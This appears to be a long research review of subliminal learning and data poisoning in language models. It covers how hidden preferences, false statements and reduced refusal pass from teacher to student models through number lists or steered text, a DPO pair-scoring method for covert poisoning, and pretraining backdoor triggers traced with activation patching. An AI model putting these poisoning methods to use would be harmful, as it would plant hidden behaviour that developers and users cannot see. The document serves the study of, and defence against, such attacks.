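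For Qwen with the cat prompt, the student vector came from layer 10, the teacher vector used to generate the lists came from layer 23, and the vector the researchers ablated came from layer 20. They applied these different vectors at different strengths, and in some tests at every layer at once. This doesn't refute the single-direction explanation, because a trait can have a related direction at each layer, but no one fixed vector passed all four tests. Blank and colleagues also don't describe a control run in which they reset or ablated a random direction.

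They report two further weaknesses. Gemma-3-4B showed much weaker subliminal learning than Qwen, so the evidence comes mainly from one model. Their main Qwen students trained for only two passes through the data, and the results were less clear after ten. Longer training may spread the preference over more directions, but they did not establish the reason.

The explanation may not extend beyond language models either. A small image classifier, the student, can learn to recognise digits from a teacher model's outputs that have nothing to do with digits. Blank and colleagues let such a student change only its biases, which are constants added at each layer and work much like steering vectors. Its accuracy stayed near the 10% expected from guessing, compared with over 50% when all its weights could change.

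### A vector with a switch

In Nief and colleagues' experiments, students trained under Qwen's default system prompt mostly lost their preference under a different one, whereas a steering vector that is always on should produce the preference under any system prompt. To find out why, the researchers switched the LoRA additions on and off at individual tokens while the student answered. Most of the preference for cats or eagles remained when the additions were on only at the word "Qwen" in the system prompt, and very little remained when they were on everywhere except at that word.

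They then copied the outputs of the student's early MLP layers into the original model while it ran under a ChatGPT prompt. The preference appeared there too when they copied the outputs to any of several positions in the text, but not when they copied them to the last token before the answer. The signal therefore works in other contexts once it is present, but the student only generates it in a context like the one it saw in training.

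Both activations subtracted to get a student vector depend on the system prompt. An investigator who tests a suspect model with a different system prompt from the one used in training may therefore get a vector that contains little of the preference. The low result would look like evidence that the model has no such direction.

### Predicting which animals transfer

Only some preferences transfer through number lists. If the student acquires its preference by learning the teacher vector, a preference should transfer only when that vector can produce it. Blank and colleagues tested this with 16 animals. For each animal, they steered the original Qwen model with the teacher vector and recorded the highest rate at which it named the animal. Separately, they trained a student on that animal's number lists.

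Strong steering can make a model say the target animal's name in reply to almost anything. So when the researchers ran the same test on two other models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B, they counted only settings at which the model named that animal as its *least* favourite less than 10% of the time.

The steering rates predicted the students' preferences fairly well in Qwen, with a correlation of $\rho = 0.752$. The vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs never made the original model name those animals, and none of the four preferences transferred. The two other models showed the same general pattern. But with only 16 animals, the true correlation in Qwen could plausibly be between about 0.4 and 0.9.

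The peacock was at first an exception. Its vector steered well, but the student showed no preference for peacocks after two passes through the data. After ten passes, it named them at about the same rate as under steering. A failed transfer may therefore mean that training stopped too soon.

The prediction is useful because steering takes far less computation than training a student. But it is weaker evidence about the mechanism than the interventions are, because some animals may be easier for a model to name. That would raise both the steering rate and the transfer rate even if the student learned its preference in some other way.

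### Learning a vector that has no visible effect

A student can also learn a vector that has no recognisable meaning. Blank and colleagues steered teachers with random vectors, had them generate 100,000 number lists for each vector, and trained students on the lists. The cosine between a student's shift and its teacher's vector was above 0.5 within 1,000 steps. The students also became better at predicting the steered number lists, and their later layers changed in much the same way as those of a steered model.

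The researchers also used vectors for seven styles, including pirate speech, Shakespearean English and conciseness. Students learned all seven vectors, but a style showed up clearly in a student's ordinary answers only if the vector could produce it in the teacher. The vectors for baby talk and Gen-Z slang worked less than 20% of the time in the teacher and had little effect on the students' style.

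The likely explanation is that adding any vector to the residual stream has many effects. A cat vector makes the model more likely to mention cats, but it also slightly changes the probabilities of the numbers the model writes. Filtering removes the mentions of cats and leaves the changes to the numbers. The easiest way for a student to reproduce those changes is to shift its own activations in the same direction. If that direction makes mentions of cats more likely, the student will mention cats more often too. With a random vector, the student learns the shift in the same way, but nobody asks a question that would reveal it.

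Blank and colleagues measured how much of the prompt's effect on the numbers the teacher vector accounts for. They used the average loss per token, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. On the teacher's number lists, the original model had a loss of 0.727. Giving it the cat prompt lowered the loss by 0.141. Adding half the teacher vector at a single token position lowered it by 0.045, about 32% of the prompt's effect. The rest of the effect comes from something else or from other positions.

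The side effects on numbers depend on the details of the model. This would explain why Cloud and colleagues found that the preference passes only between copies of the same model. In a direct check, vectors from Qwen and OLMo mostly helped to predict text from the same model.

A trait can also be hard to measure because a model may learn it before its answers show it. In *Subliminal Learning Happens at Every Rank*, Feng (2026) tracked a Qwen student as it trained on 500,000 number lists. The student almost never named cats in the first thousand steps, but the probability it gave to the word "cat" rose smoothly from the start. The standard way of sampling answers discards unlikely words, so the trait did not show in the answers until "cat" became likely enough to pass the cut-off. An investigator with access to the probabilities could have detected it much earlier.

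### Building the teacher from a known vector

A system prompt affects a model in many ways, so the teacher vector only approximates what the teacher is doing. *Subliminal Steering* (Morgulis and Hewitt, 2026) uses a teacher with no special prompt. This teacher differs from the original model only by a vector that the researchers added, so they know exactly what the student should learn.

One experiment trained a steering vector instead of computing it as a difference of means. The vector started close to zero and was adjusted, with the model's weights fixed, until adding it made the model give the target answer. The steered model then generated lists of numbers, and student models were trained on 10,000 of them. The experiment covered four models of 3 to 7 billion weights, nine animals, and eight false or harmful statements such as "Barack Obama is the CEO of Apple", with four random seeds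 for each.

In all four models, students of steered teachers acquired stronger animal preferences than students of prompted teachers. Prompting had a clear effect in only one, Qwen2.5-7B. The false statements also transferred, though less visibly. Students assigned them a higher probability than before but still rarely produced them.

Morgulis and Hewitt then looked for the vector inside the students. As expected, fine-tuning had shifted the students' activations towards it. When they subtracted the vector from the teacher instead of adding it, the students' activations generally shifted in the opposite direction. When they steered the teacher only from a later layer onwards, the student's shift also peaked at a later layer. The shift appeared on number prompts, on questions about animals and on unrelated questions such as how to defrost a freezer. This is strong evidence that number lists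 can carry the particular vector behind a preference as well as the preference itself.

They also tried to recover the vector from the number lists alone. They took a fresh copy of the model, froze its weights, and trained a single added vector to predict the lists. For the animals, the average cosine between the recovered vector and the true one ranged from 0.52 in Llama-3.2-3B to 0.75 in DeepSeek-7B. The cosines for the statements varied more. In Qwen, the cosine was 0.97 for "AI is superior to humans" but only 0.16 for a statement that the world is going to end.

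When the researchers added a recovered vector to the model at increasing strength and asked neutral questions such as "Who are you?", the answers often revealed the hidden statement. GPT-4o could usually describe the bias from these answers without a hint.

This method might help inspect suspect data, but only if we know how the data was made. It assumes that the teacher had one fixed vector added across a continuous band of layers, and in preliminary tests it failed on data from prompted teachers. That failure limits what the experiment can establish about ordinary subliminal learning. A prompt's effect may be too weak or varied to recover as a single vector from the data, even though Blank and colleagues extracted a useful approximation from the teacher itself.

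Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) applied this approach to refusals in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*. They steered teachers away from refusing, then trained students on the teachers' answers to harmless requests. In Qwen2.5-7B, this passed on up to 61% of the teacher's increase in harmful compliance. They did not test a random direction for comparison.

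### Whether the optimizer matters

Blank and colleagues found that whether the student acquired the preference could depend on its optimizer. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves each weight in proportion to its gradient, which measures how strongly that weight affects the error. Adaptive methods such as Adam also divide each weight's step by the typical size of its recent gradients, so a weight with small gradients can move about as far as one with large gradients. The preference transferred reliably with Adam but not with SGD. SGD still failed when the researchers adjusted its learning rate to reach about the same final error as Adam.

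They traced this to a small share of the LoRA weights with unusually large gradients. The number lists push the student towards the teacher vector weakly but consistently. Under SGD, the weights with large gradients dominate each step and drown out that push. To test this, they froze the tenth of the weights with the largest gradients and trained the rest by SGD with one shared step size, and the preference transferred. This suggests that subliminal learning doesn't need an adaptive optimizer, only some way to stop a few weights from dominating.

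Other researchers did get transfer with plain SGD. Nief and colleagues found that SGD and another optimizer, Muon, worked about as well as their usual version of Adam, but Blank and colleagues tried those settings and could not reproduce the result. Morgulis and Hewitt also succeeded with SGD after searching for a suitable learning rate, which for Qwen was 0.3, 1,500 times the rate they used with Adam. Their steered teachers produce a stronger signal than prompted ones, so their success does not settle the disagreement. SGD can clearly pass on a hidden vector, but nobody has explained why it works with prompted teachers for one group and not for another.

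### Full fine-tuning needs more data

Blank and colleagues, like Nief and colleagues, saw no subliminal learning under full fine-tuning. When they used steered teachers, the effect did appear, but more weakly than under LoRA. The cosine similarity between the student's shift and the teacher's vector was above 0.3 for every trait, compared with more than 0.5 under LoRA, and the student's answers showed the styles less often. They concluded that full fine-tuning installs the vector too weakly for an ordinary prompted preference to show in the student.

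Feng's results point to the amount of data instead. Earlier studies had compared LoRA ranks at one shared learning rate, though low ranks need a higher learning rate than high ranks. After Feng tuned the learning rate for each rank, low-rank students acquired the preference from 10,000 lists, while high-rank and fully fine-tuned students needed more. Every LoRA rank worked with 250,000 lists, and full fine-tuning came close to matching them as the number approached a million. Feng excluded any student whose stories had become incoherent, so broken models do not explain the high rates of the preference.

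Feng also found that Blank and colleagues had used the same random seed for each of about 30,000 requests to the teacher, which made the lists in their released data less varied. The first number of each list had about as much variety as a random choice among 100 numbers, compared with nearly 800 in freshly generated lists. This flaw may have made transfer harder in Blank and colleagues' full fine-tuning runs, though transfer still required far more than 10,000 lists with Feng's own data, which did not have the flaw.

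Adding new lists strengthened the preference more than making extra passes through the same ones. At high ranks, 40 passes through 10,000 lists raised the preference above its baseline, but two passes through 25,800 lists raised it further with about an eighth as much training.

### Why so many examples are needed

The student may need so many lists because a few hundred contain too little information about the trait, or because they contain enough but noise hides it. In *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested these explanations by using steered teachers and training students in two ways. One student learned from the numbers the teacher wrote, while the other saw the same lists but learned from the probabilities the teacher gave to every possible next token. These probabilities contain no sampling noise because they record the whole distribution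 from which the teacher drew each token.

In both cases the student was a frozen model with one trainable vector, so the researchers could compare its vector directly with the teacher's. Training on the probabilities recovered the teacher's vector almost exactly from a few hundred lists, while training on the written numbers gave a clearly worse match even with tens of thousands. A small dataset therefore already contained the trait, but noise in the written numbers made it harder to recover.

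Their explanation starts from the fact that some directions in the residual stream affect the next number much more than others. Let $\lambda$ measure how strongly a direction affects the numbers, let $t$ be the teacher vector's component along it, and let $\eta$ be the learning rate. After $k$ training steps, the student's component is approximately

$$\left[1 - (1 - \eta\lambda)^k\right]\left(t - \frac{\xi}{\lambda}\right)$$

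where $\xi$ is the sampling noise, which is zero for a student trained on the probabilities. The first bracket grows from near 0 to 1 as training continues, and it grows slowly when $\lambda$ is small. The noise term $\xi/\lambda$ has a typical size of $1/\sqrt{\lambda N}$, where $N$ is the number of tokens in the training data. Directions with a small $\lambda$ are therefore both slow to learn and especially noisy.

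Suppose the teacher vector has a component of 3 along a direction with $\lambda = 1$ and a component of 4 along one with $\lambda = 0.01$, and that $\eta = 0.5$. After one step, the student's vector is (1.5, 0.02), and its cosine similarity with the teacher's (3, 4) is only 0.61. The table tracks the second component, whose true value is 4.

| Steps | Learned without noise | Typical noise with 4 tokens | Typical noise with 400 tokens |
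|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.003 |
| 100 | 1.58 | 1.97 | 0.20 |
| 1,000 | 3.97 | 4.97 | 0.50 |

The student can train for longer when it has more data. With 4 tokens, it learns best with around 100 training steps, because by 1,000 the noise is larger than the component it is meant to learn. With 400 tokens, it can train for 1,000 steps and get close to the right value.

Chen and colleagues saw the same pattern in Qwen2.5-7B. With 500 lists, the student's error was lowest after 100 steps. The best stopping point came later each time they doubled the number of lists, reaching 880 steps with 8,000 lists. An untrained student has an error of 1 on this scale. With 500 lists, the error reached 2.76 after 1,000 steps, so the student's vector was further from the teacher's than before training.

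The explanation also fits Feng's finding about repeated passes, since training on the same lists again repeats the same noise. New answers average out the noise, even when the prompts are reused. Chen and colleagues found that sampling many answers to 500 prompts worked as well as using new prompts each time. The explanation may also account for why SGD worked in their experiments, because their student is a single vector, with no LoRA weights that could have outsized gradients.

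A developer who trains a student on a teacher's full probabilities, a common way to make a smaller model, might therefore pass on a hidden trait with far less data than the number-list experiments suggest. Chen and colleagues have shown this only for a known vector and a student that trains nothing else. They leave open whether noise is also the main obstacle when the trait comes from a system prompt and the student is trained with LoRA or by updating all its weights.

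## Trying to recreate the poison with steered text

A student trained on number lists learns something close to its teacher's steering vector, and Phantom Transfer might work the same way. Thousands of faintly pro-Catholic answers could leave a model with an always-on vector for liking Catholicism. Draganov and colleagues tested this idea by steering the teacher instead of giving it a system prompt. The steered teacher's text mostly failed to pass on the preference, but the experiment changed several things at once.

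### Overt text with a weak effect

Gemma-3-4B answered 500 instructions twice, once normally and once under a system prompt to favour the target. The steering vector is the average difference between the middle-layer activations for the two answers. Gemma-3-4B then answered 10,000 Alpaca instructions with this vector added. It was still asked to be brief, but there was no system prompt about the target, and the answers were not filtered. This was repeated at strengths from 0 to 2, and Gemma-3-12B and OLMo-2 were fine-tuned on the results.

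At strength 2, the sentiment was obvious. When asked why someone might visit a zoo, the pro-Catholic teacher described a person "observing the intricate beauty of God's creation". When asked to turn the word "Hello" upside down, it described the word as "reflected in the divine light". The pro-Stalin teacher suggested Kara as a nickname for Karen and added "a firm hand, like a leader".

The students hardly picked this up. Their neighbourhood scores, which also count close relatives of the target, were below 20% in most settings and never above 26%. OLMo-2 had scored 92% for Catholicism after training on much subtler text written by a prompted Gemma-3-12B. The 26% probably overstates the effect of steering, because it is the highest of many noisy scores and one OLMo-2 model trained on clean text had reached 12%.

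Draganov and colleagues also tried the 12B model as the teacher, took vectors from three-quarters of the way through the model and from its final layer, and steered towards Reagan, Catholicism and the UK. The text was again overt and the scores were low. A poor choice of layer or target is therefore unlikely to explain the failure, but all these runs made the vector in the same way.

### Comparison with steering that worked

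A steered teacher model can pass on a preference to a student model through lists of numbers. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, prompted Gemma 2B and Llama-3.1-8B to talk about each of 55 animals and recorded the activations at the start of the reply. Each animal's steering vector was its activation minus the average over all 55. Teachers steered with these vectors wrote 30,000 number lists per animal, and students trained on an animal's lists came to prefer that animal.

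| | Draganov and colleagues | Blank and colleagues | Hadley and Gultepe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | Gemma-3-4B | Qwen2.5-7B or Gemma-3-4B | Gemma 2B or Llama-3.1-8B |
| Student | Gemma-3-12B or OLMo-2-13B | Same model as the teacher | Same model as the teacher |
| Source of the vector | Middle layer, favourable answers minus neutral ones | Start of the reply, trait prompt minus neutral prompt | Start of the reply, one animal minus the average animal |
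| Text | Answers to everyday instructions | Number lists | Number lists |
| Filtering | None | Anything related to the trait | Wrong format only |
| Trait | Liking a religion, leader or country | Mainly liking an animal | Liking an animal |
| Preference passed on | Weakly at best | Yes | Yes |

The most important difference is in the second row. The steered text may have failed to reproduce the poison because it lacked whatever makes prompted text work. Or it may have failed to transfer because it contained a signal that only another Gemma-3-4B could use. Gemma-3-12B doesn't count as the same model because it has different weights and a residual stream of a different width.

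A Gemma-3-4B student would help to separate the two possibilities, because *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) showed that this model can acquire preferences from the prompted Phantom Transfer datasets. The extra runs may already include a teacher and student that are the same model, since Gemma-3-12B was one of their teachers and was also a student in the main steering experiment. The appendix that reports these runs doesn't name their students, but if Gemma-3-12B was among them, the low scores would be strong evidence against a pure failure to transfer.

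Another result suggests that a model can have trouble using even overt text from a different model. Blank and colleagues tested whether vectors from Qwen and OLMo help to predict each other's text. Steering OLMo with its own vectors made it worse at predicting Qwen's number lists and had no effect on its predictions of Qwen's ordinary, unfiltered text. Between two versions of OLMo-3-7B, steering helped with both kinds of text. The difficulty can't be general, because prompted text from Gemma-3 does change OLMo-2's preferences.

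The comparison with prompted text also lacks a matched control. The prompted datasets were much larger and came from bigger models, so these runs don't show how well 10,000 *prompted* answers from Gemma-3-4B would have worked.

Some steered answers were also long, despite the request for brevity. One story about a farmer runs to ten sentences, while typical prompted answers are a few words. A student model trained on such text might learn to write more pious stories without changing which religion it names in a five-word answer.

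### Whether the vector contained a preference

The vector came from comparing openly favourable answers with neutral ones, so it may represent writing about God more than liking Catholicism. In experiments with animal preferences, Blank and colleagues found that number lists passed on a preference only if the vector could make the original model name the animal as its favourite. Draganov and colleagues give examples of the steered text but don't report how often the steered teacher named the target as its own favourite. If it rarely did, the students had little preference to inherit, and their low scores are almost no evidence about Phantom Transfer.

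Training the vector, as Morgulis and Hewitt did, avoids this problem. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) uses a similar set-up, training the vector on 50 sample answers that name the target animal. It adds the vector at every token and in every layer except the first two and last two, using the highest strength that still produces well-formed number lists. The same method could produce a vector that makes Gemma-3-4B name Catholicism as its favourite religion. That vector would be a much better starting point for repeating the experiment.

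### From "doesn't really work" to a narrower claim

In *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, a blog post from February 2026, the researchers wrote that the attack "doesn't really work with steering vectors". They took this as evidence against the idea that the poison plants an always-on vector. They also concluded that the attack must involve more than slipping target-related words into the text, because the steered text had far more of these words and worked less well. In an early version of the paper, they treated the failure as another reason to doubt the existing explanations and admitted that it was unclear what the poison was.

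Draganov and colleagues weakened their claim in the latest version. They now say that their own steering method didn't reproduce the strong transfer, but they don't rule out that other methods could, citing Blank and colleagues. They still conclude that overt sentiment alone doesn't guarantee a strong effect on the student, and the data supports this.

The narrower claim is also better because the original hypothesis was about what the *student* learns, while the experiment steered the *teacher*. A student could learn a vector from prompted text even if no steered teacher could write equally effective text. A more direct test would start with a Gemma-3-12B or OLMo-2 student that has acquired the preference from prompted text. The investigator would subtract the activations of a student trained on clean text from those of the poisoned student, then add the resulting vector to the clean student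 and remove it from the poisoned one.

The outcome is hard to predict, because the evidence from number lists is mixed. Hadley and Gultepe found that students of steered teachers had shifted towards the teacher's vector, and that the shift peaked sharply at the layer where the researchers had added it. When they converted the average shift directly into words, the top results for the cat and dog students were forms of "cat" and "dog". Students of prompted teachers had preferences that were as strong or stronger, but their shifts showed no such peak and converted into words that were mostly unrelated to the animal. Training a single vector on the prompted lists also failed.

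This seems to contradict Blank and colleagues, who found that students of prompted teachers do learn the teacher's vector, but the two groups used different vectors. Hadley and Gultepe compared both kinds of student with a vector for *talking about* cats, while Blank and colleagues used the shift caused by the prompt to *love* cats. A student could learn that shift without moving towards the vector for talking about cats. A study of Phantom Transfer students would therefore need to compare them with the shift caused by the actual system prompt.

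### Explanations tied to one model

If steering in the teacher doesn't explain the poison, something else about the text must, and one candidate is token entanglement. *It's Owl in the Numbers* (Zur, Loftus and colleagues, 2025) proposed this explanation for number lists. To choose the next token, a model compares its final residual stream, a vector of a few thousand numbers, with a direction for each of tens of thousands of tokens. These directions can't all be at right angles to one another, so raising the probability of one token also raises that of others. If "owl" overlaps with "087", a teacher that is more likely to write "owl" will also write "087" slightly more often. Training a student to write "087" will then make it slightly more likely to write "owl".

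A reader of the LessWrong version of *It's Owl in the Numbers* objected that limited space doesn't make the overlaps large, because random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles. Any strong overlap would need another cause, such as the way training arranged the tokens.

If entanglement explains the effect, the effect should depend on particular tokens, and the student should say the animal's name more readily in any context. Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, found that the effect doesn't need entangled tokens. The evidence on the second prediction is mixed. Blank and colleagues report that their cat-loving students never name the cat as their least favourite animal, but the owl student in the GPT-4.1 nano replication sometimes named the owl as its least favourite. Entanglement is an even less likely explanation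 for Phantom Transfer, which works between model families and survives paraphrasing.

Schrodi and colleagues instead trace the effect to divergence tokens. Suppose an owl-loving teacher continues "654, 823," with 571. If teachers that love cats or dogs would also have written 571, the number contains almost no information about owls. If they would have written something else, it is a divergence token. These tokens are rare, but leaving them out of the training loss removed most of the effect. The researchers also found that fine-tuning a single early layer was enough to transfer the preference, and that small changes such as paraphrasing the prompts usually suppressed the transfer.

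This is strong evidence about where the signal is in a number list, but it doesn't explain how an unusual number makes a student like owls, or why Phantom Transfer survives changes of wording and model. Divergence tokens must exist in the Phantom Transfer text too, for example wherever a pro-UK teacher writes "optimisation" and a pro-Reagan one writes "optimization". The steered text should be full of them, since few other teachers would mention divine light when asked to flip a word. If having more of them were enough, the steered text should have worked very well.

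Hadley and Gultepe propose that number lists pass a trait from teacher to student through accidental connections in the weights rather than through meaning. They tested this by adding random noise to a model's weights and using the same noisy copy as both teacher and student. Noise should blur any meaningful link between cats and numbers, such as a cat's nine lives, but create new accidental links that teacher and student share. The transfer became 1.9 times stronger in Gemma and 1.3 times stronger in Llama. They note that noise need not be the only cause. Their account explains why the teacher and student must start from the same weights, which Phantom Transfer doesn't require.

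### Explanations that could cross between models

Log-linearity offers a more general account. It comes from *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (2026) by Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues, who produce a hidden preference without generating any text. They start with an existing set of preference data, in which each prompt $p$ has a preferred response $r^+$ and a rejected one $r^-$. Feng and colleagues give the formula that scores each pair by how much a system prompt $s$, such as one to love owls, shifts the teacher $\pi$ towards the preferred response:

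$$w = \big[\log \pi(r^+ \mid p, s) - \log \pi(r^- \mid p, s)\big] - \big[\log \pi(r^+ \mid p) - \log \pi(r^- \mid p)\big]$$

Suppose that $r^+$ describes a walk in the woods at night and $r^-$ describes a meal out. Without the owl prompt, the teacher gives them log-probabilities of −40 and −38, so the walk is 2 lower than the meal. With the prompt, the log-probabilities are −39 and −40, so the walk is 1 higher. The pair's score is the change in this difference, 1 − (−2) = 3, although neither response mentions owls. The method keeps the pairs with the highest scores and trains the student on them with DPO.

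To see why this might work, assume that a log-probability is roughly the product of two vectors, $\psi(s)$ for the system prompt and $\phi(p, r)$ for the prompt and response. This is the sense in which the model is log-linear. The score then becomes

$$w \approx \big[\psi(s) - \psi(\text{none})\big] \cdot \big[\phi(p, r^+) - \phi(p, r^-)\big]$$

The first bracket is the change made by the owl prompt, which is the same for every pair. The second is the direction in which a pair pushes the student. Pairs with high scores push the student partly in the direction of the owl prompt. Each push may be slight and mostly unrelated to the prompt, but the unrelated parts tend to cancel while the shared part adds up, so the student ends up behaving as if it had the prompt.

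Phantom Transfer could work similarly without any selection, because a teacher's answers are on average more likely with its system prompt than without it. If models from different companies have similar $\phi$ vectors, the preference should also transfer between them. Feng and colleagues used OLMo-2-1B as teacher, scorer and student, so their successful owl experiments don't test transfer between different models.

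They did find that the two kinds of poison respond alike to some training choices. In both cases, the student picked up the preference more strongly with LoRA than with full fine-tuning. Holding the student closer to its starting point usually strengthened the preference, though one might expect this to protect the student. These results fit the idea that both preferences are simple changes to the student, but two quite different mechanisms could both be simple.

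The result with steered text is hard to explain if log-linearity holds. A remark about God's creation must be far more likely under a prompt to love Catholicism than without one, so each overt answer should push the student strongly in the intended direction. Either the approximation fails for such text, or pushing the student towards talking about God has little effect on which religion it names as its favourite.

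The shared-associations hypothesis explains the transfer between families most directly. Draganov and colleagues suggest that models pretrained on similar text may link a country or faith with the same writing habits. If so, the preference should survive a faithful paraphrase, which it mostly does, and a careful reader should be able to find traces of those habits in the text. According to Feng and colleagues, follow-up investigations by Conmy and by Casademunt and colleagues found such traces, and people and language-model judges could often identify the preference by reading the data.

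The main evidence against this hypothesis is that removing the answers a well-informed judge found suspicious made little difference. But that judge rated one answer at a time, and a trace too faint to make any single answer suspicious could still be clear across thousands. The failure of the steered text is harder to explain, since "vibrant faith" and "God's rhythms" ought to be strongly associated with Christianity in any model, and Christianity would count as a success under the neighbourhood score. The hypothesis also doesn't explain why GPT-4.1 learned much more from its own pro-UK text than other models did, so it probably needs to be combined with a model-specific signal.

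### An experiment to separate them

A cleaner experiment would pair each kind of teacher, prompted and steered, with each kind of student, the same model as the teacher and a different one. Three of these four combinations already have results for ordinary text, but they come from runs with different teachers and amounts of data.

| Teacher | Student | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted | Same model | Works: 62% named Catholicism (Gemma-3-12B) |
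| Prompted | Different model | Works: 42% named Catholicism (Gemma-3-12B to OLMo-2) |
| Steered | Same model | Unknown |
| Steered | Different model | Weak: neighbourhood score of 26% at most |

All four should use the same instructions, number of answers, filters and request for brevity, and each student needs a clean control. The investigator should first adjust the steering until the steered teacher names the target as its favourite about as often as the prompted teacher does. Several training runs per combination would be better than one, and it would help to ask each question several times, as Feng and colleagues did, drawing eight answers to each of the 50 questions.

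If the steered text works on the same model but not on a different one, steering probably produces only a model-specific signal, and the prompt must add something that also affects other models. Shared associations would be the leading candidate. If the steered text fails on both, even though the teacher clearly has the preference, a single vector doesn't reproduce what the prompt does to the text. If it works on both, the way the vector was made probably caused the original failure.

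These four combinations can't separate explanations that predict the same pattern, such as entanglement and divergence tokens, so the investigator would need some further tests on the prompted text:

- Leave the divergence tokens out of the training loss. If the preference survives in a different model, they aren't the main carrier there.
- Measure how much more likely each dataset is, according to the *student's* original model, with a prompt to love the target than without it. Log-linearity predicts that the dataset with the larger difference should have the stronger effect. This needs no training, and the existing steered and prompted datasets would be enough for a first check.
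- Repeat the noise test with everyday answers in place of number lists. Noise should strengthen a signal that depends on accidental connections and weaken one that depends on shared associations.

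## Finding what a trigger switches on inside the model

Most of the steering experiments so far dealt with preferences that are always on. A backdoor involves more steps, because the model has to recognise the trigger, carry that information through its layers and then change its output, possibly doing each in a different place. A steering vector that produces the planted behaviour may act only on the last step. *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms Of Backdoored Language Models* (2023), an early attempt to reverse-engineer such models, used backdoors added by fine-tuning and found that the MLP parts mattered most. More recent work traces triggers planted during pretraining, using activation patching and sparse autoencoders.

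### Models with two harmless triggers

Much of this work uses Gaperon, a family of French-English models. In *Gaperon*, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) put two triggers into the pretraining text, each a sequence of three Latin words. One trigger makes the model continue an English text in French, and the other makes it continue in German. Each trigger had 25,600 poisoned samples, and each sample appeared once among the 2 to 4 trillion training tokens.

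The smallest model, usually called 1B, switched to French 91.2% of the time and to German 89.6%. The rates were about 98% to 99% for the 8B model and 99% for the 24B model, which is larger than any model that Souly and colleagues pretrained. These results are weak evidence about the effect of model size, because the rates for both larger models are close to 100% and the trigger's share of the training text was twice as large for the 24B model as for the 8B model.

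A language switch is harmless and easy to measure. But Gaperon could already write French, so the poison only had to connect the trigger to an existing ability. The same five researchers at the French institute Inria and Sorbonne University wrote all three studies of Gaperon's internals described here, so agreement between the studies is not independent confirmation.

### Activation patching

Activation patching compares two runs of the same model on inputs that differ only in the feature of interest. For a trigger that makes the model switch to French, the inputs could be an English text followed by either the real trigger or a corrupted version of it. The researcher saves the activations from the run with the real trigger, then repeats the run with the corrupted trigger, replacing the activation at one place in the model with the saved activation from the same place. If the output moves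 towards French, that place carries information about the trigger.

A common way to score the result is

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{corrupt}}}{D_{\text{real}} - D_{\text{corrupt}}}$$

where $D$ measures how strongly the model favours French words over English ones as the next token. Suppose $D$ is 5.5 with the real trigger and −0.9 with the corrupted one. If patching one MLP raises it from −0.9 to 3.1, the recovery is 4.0 / 6.4, or about 63%.

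The researcher can also patch in the opposite direction, putting a corrupted activation into the run with the real trigger. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) shows why the two directions can give different results. In its example, a small model responds to the words "Nobel Peace". One component passes on information about "Nobel", and a neuron combines it with "Peace". Restoring only the neuron's output brings back the response, so the neuron is sufficient. Restoring only the information about "Nobel" has no effect, because "Peace" is still missing. But corrupting either word, the component or the neuron stops the response, so all of them are necessary. A component may therefore be essential even if it scores close to zero when restored on its own.

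### Where the model recognises the trigger

In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) patched all three sizes of Gaperon. To check that the results did not just reflect a response to Latin, they compared each language's real trigger with ten fake Latin triggers that had the same number of tokens.

They first patched each layer at each token of the trigger. In most cases, the information had collected at the trigger's last token by 7.5% to 25% of the way through the model. The exception was the German trigger in the 1B model, whose signal appeared first at an earlier token and reached the last one only around layer 12 of 16.

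They then patched individual attention heads. Each layer has many heads, which select which earlier tokens to read and what to copy from them. The researchers replaced each head's output with its average output from runs with the real trigger, and ranked the heads by how much this raised the probability of the first French or German token. They made a second ranking without any trigger, by comparing runs on English passages with runs on their translations. This identified the heads that normally carry information about which language to write in.

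They compared the top ten heads in the two rankings using the Jaccard index, the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on either. In the 8B model, the index was 0.33 for French (five shared heads out of fifteen different ones) and 0.43 for German (six out of fourteen). Across all model sizes, it ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, or three to six shared heads. The 8B model has 1,024 heads, so two random lists of ten would share only about 0.1 heads on average.

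Two lists of heads could easily overlap more than random lists do, because some heads may strongly affect the next token whatever the behaviour. But the top shared head also seems to have the same function in both situations. Its average output after the French trigger resembled its output after French text, with a cosine similarity of 0.37 or more in the two larger models, and the same was true for German. The only poor match was French in the 1B model, at 0.13. Outputs for different languages were much less alike. The language heads are also unlikely to be a side effect of the poison, since largely the same heads responded to Italian and Spanish, which have no triggers.

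Lasnier and colleagues conclude that the triggers work through the model's existing language components rather than through new, separate ones. Only some of the evidence holds at every model size.

| | 1B | 8B | 24B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal reaches the last trigger token | Early for French, around layer 12 of 16 for German | In the first 7.5% to 12.5% of the model | In the first 4 to 7 layers |
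| Top-ten heads shared by the two triggers | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Removing shared heads disrupts German text | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Removing shared heads disrupts French text | Yes | Hardly | Hardly |

The second row suggests that larger models handle the two triggers more similarly, although this rests on a difference of three heads across three models. The main weakness is in the last row: in the two larger models, removing the heads shared by the French trigger and natural French reduced the predictability of French continuations barely more than removing random heads did. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that Gaperon's large amount of French training gave it other ways to produce French. If so, these heads can help produce French but are not necessary for it, and a defender could not disable the French trigger by removing them.

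### A signal that language probes miss

In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) followed the French trigger through all 32 layers of the 8B model and described three stages. They corrupted the trigger by replacing its nine token vectors with random noise.

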